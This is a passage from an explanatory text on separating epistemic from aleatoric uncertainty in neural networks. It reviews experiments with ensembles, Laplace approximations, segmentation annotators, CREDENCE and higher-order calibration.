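The second ensemble is much further from the truth, but the two parts that a program can compute add up to only 0.29 bits. Computing the bias requires knowing the true probabilities, so the decomposition shows that the missed hypothesis contributes to the bias but doesn't help identify that hypothesis.

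The loss also runs in an unusual direction. If a picture is certainly American, the true probability of "Soviet" is zero, and a network that gives it even 0.01 has an infinite average loss. Alamri and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage because it penalises predictions of implausible outcomes. For clearly labelled photographs, however, it gives almost every network an infinite loss. Their derivation shows where the formulas come from, but experiments are needed to test whether each part tracks its intended source of uncertainty.

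### Whether the two estimates separate in practice

Wimmer and colleagues doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A learner that knows nothing about a fair coin should arguably have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are measured on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even though a fair coin is maximally random. The entropy formulas avoid this result only by violating one of Wimmer and colleagues' axioms. They still give the coin 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty instead of the true 1 bit, and this estimate depends on what the learner knows.

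Experiments confirm the dependence. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks, and Laplace approximations with ten samples, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using between 1% and 100% of the training images. Adding training images does not make any image more or less ambiguous, so the researchers expected the aleatoric estimate to approach a steady value from below. The estimate instead started high and fell in three of the four cases.

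They then reduced the resolution to 3 × 3 pixels and below. The ensembles' aleatoric estimates rose as expected, but their epistemic estimates stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed. This second result is less troubling than the first, because a full training set may provide good evidence that such a coarse image does not determine the label.

A third experiment compared the ensemble and the Laplace approximation on inputs unlike the training data. The networks learned to separate tall rectangles from wide ones, then received nearly square ones. The ensemble mostly raised its aleatoric estimate, while the Laplace approximation mostly raised its epistemic one. On irregular polygons, the ensemble raised both estimates, while the Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic one. The same shape could therefore count as ambiguous or unfamiliar depending on which approximate posterior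 was used.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, measured the rank correlation between mutual information and expected conditional entropy. On ImageNet, it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that output a second-order distribution. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones for models to learn from. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates from a related decomposition, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

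Mucsányi and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.15 on ImageNet between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from Gaussians fitted to the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to disagreement among annotators. Low correlation is a weak requirement, though, since a random number would also meet it. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it was the only score trained on the same corruptions at the same strength as in the test. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

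A correlation over a whole test set can also hide differences on the few hard photographs that a detector would refer to a person. Most test photographs are probably easy, and both estimates are small whenever all the sampled networks are confident and agree, so the estimates could correlate strongly overall and still differ on the hard ones. However, a more direct comparison also went against the standard formulas. Mucsányi and colleagues took the best of the twelve methods at detecting corrupted images and replaced its best-performing score with the epistemic estimate. The method then lost its advantage over an ordinary network.

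### Ambiguity drawn by several annotators

Medical images allow a closer test because several doctors often outline the same structure. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel, so researchers can compare its uncertainty with the places where the doctors' outlines differ. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested five ways of producing predictions on artificial shapes, lung scans and street scenes.

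On the artificial shapes, only the aleatoric measures followed the simulated disagreement. On the lung scans, where four radiologists had outlined nodules and differed mainly at the borders, the epistemic measures often followed the disagreement too. On all the data sets, epistemic measures were better than aleatoric ones at detecting unfamiliar images, and their advantage was larger when the familiar images were more ambiguous.

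Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* that Kahl and colleagues never combined a method for aleatoric uncertainty with one for epistemic uncertainty. They also consider the street scenes a poor test, because Kahl and colleagues created the ambiguity by switching class names at random, which a few lines of hand-written code could model perfectly.

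One study trained 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of retinas, with four or five expert outlines per image. For most combinations and tasks, epistemic uncertainty was the better measure for detecting unfamiliar images and aleatoric uncertainty was the better measure of disagreement among experts, as expected. Ensembles separated the two best. With the other methods, how well unfamiliar images were detected also depended on the choice of aleatoric method, which should not happen if the parts are separate. The epistemic values were often so small that total and aleatoric uncertainty were almost the same.

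Christensen and colleagues found a similar problem in EfficientNet image classifiers. Expected conditional entropy often detected held-out classes better than mutual information did. The two measures are coupled partly for arithmetic reasons, since a small ensemble cannot produce some combinations of their values.

Mukherjee and colleagues try to keep the parts separate by computing them from different outputs. Their system, CREDENCE, adds five small prediction heads to a language model with frozen weights and takes the variance across the heads as epistemic uncertainty. Another output learns to predict disagreement among annotators, which serves as the aleatoric score. The table gives the rank correlation of the epistemic score with mistakes and of the aleatoric score with annotators' disagreement, for an ordinary ensemble and the smallest version of CREDENCE.

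| Texts | Ensemble, mistakes | Ensemble, annotators | CREDENCE, mistakes | CREDENCE, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.201 | 0.345 | 0.251 | 0.742 |
| Comments labelled by emotion | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.183 |
| Posts labelled for hate speech | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.234 | 0.412 |

Most of the improvement is in the score that CREDENCE learns directly from annotators. Using different parameters for the two scores does not guarantee that they stay distinct, although Mukherjee and colleagues argue that it does. Both scores use the same frozen features, and separate parameters can learn to produce similar values.

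Training directly on records of human disagreement, where they exist, is a sensible way to recognise inputs like the blurred tank. It helps little with the tank in sunshine, because people would agree about that picture. Its aleatoric score should therefore be low, and the detector still depends on the heads containing both rules.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the epistemic and aleatoric parts each have a definite real-world meaning. In its example, a model gives an X-ray a 50% probability of showing a bone that needs a cast. Doctors might be split on every scan that receives this prediction, or half of the scans might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart.

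Ordinary calibration requires only that half of these scans turn out to need a cast, which is true in both cases. Higher-order calibration also requires each second-order distribution the model outputs to match the actual distribution of true label probabilities among the inputs that receive it. The model must therefore put all its weight on a probability of 0.5 in the first case and divide its weight equally between 0 and 1 in the second.

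The guarantee follows because, if the two distributions are identical, any average over one equals the same average over the other. The model's expected conditional entropy therefore equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the group. Its mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the true label probabilities from their mean. The result does not require a correct hypothesis space or exact Bayesian inference, and it applies to any method that outputs a second-order distribution, including an ensemble.

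This approach needs several independent labels for each input because, as with evidential networks, single labels cannot show how wide the distribution should be. If p is the probability that a doctor answers "cast", the probability that two doctors disagree is 2p(1 − p). They disagree on half of the scans in the first case, where p is always 1/2, and on none in the second, where p is always 0 or 1. Doubling the rate of disagreement gives the average of 4p(1 − p), an alternative to entropy that also runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of labels are therefore enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty on that scale, but Shannon entropy needs more labels per input.

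Ahdritz and colleagues' simplest procedure adds this information to an existing classifier.

1. Divide the inputs into groups, for example by the classifier's predicted probabilities.
2. Collect k independent labels for each of many inputs in a group.
3. Turn each input's labels into proportions, such as 0, 1/2 or 1 when k is 2.
4. Use the collection of proportions as the second-order distribution for every input in the group.

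The proportions only roughly approximate the true probabilities. With C classes and k labels per input, they add an error of at most C / (2√k), measured by the total difference between two label distributions, which cannot exceed 2. This bound is 0.1 for two classes and 100 labels per input, and 0.71 for ten classes and 50 labels.

The number of inputs can also grow quickly with the number of classes and labels per input. Their bound requires about 1,000 inputs to estimate the distribution of proportions in one group to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, when there are two classes and two labels per input. It requires about 8,200 with ten classes and two labels, and about 13 million with ten classes and ten labels.

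In practice, far fewer may suffice. Ahdritz and colleagues calibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier on 5,000 photographs, each with at least 50 human labels, using a scheme with 100 groups. Its aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The photographs with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly unusual but easy for people, such as objects at odd angles. People disagreed about the photographs with the lowest ratio, which were mostly poor or ambiguous images.

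Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once and so can never have a second label. Labels must also be independent, because two doctors who share misleading information would make an ambiguous scan look clear by agreeing on it.

The guarantee makes the division meaningful for groups but doesn't specify which groups to use. Suppose half the tank pictures are American, half are Soviet, and people always agree on each picture's label. A model that ignores the picture and divides its weight equally between "certainly US" and "certainly Soviet" is perfectly calibrated in the higher-order sense. Its mutual information is 1 bit for every picture, so the measure is useless for choosing which picture to ask about.

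Calibration data can reveal a conflict between rules only if they include cases where the rules disagree. If 1% of the bright pictures show US tanks and the model cannot tell those from the rest, a calibrated output puts 1% of its weight on "certainly US". Mutual information for every bright picture is then 0.08 bits, the same as when a rival rule has a posterior weight of 0.01. If the calibration pictures all come from the original two days, a model that passes the calibration test perfectly still confidently labels the sunny US tank "Soviet".
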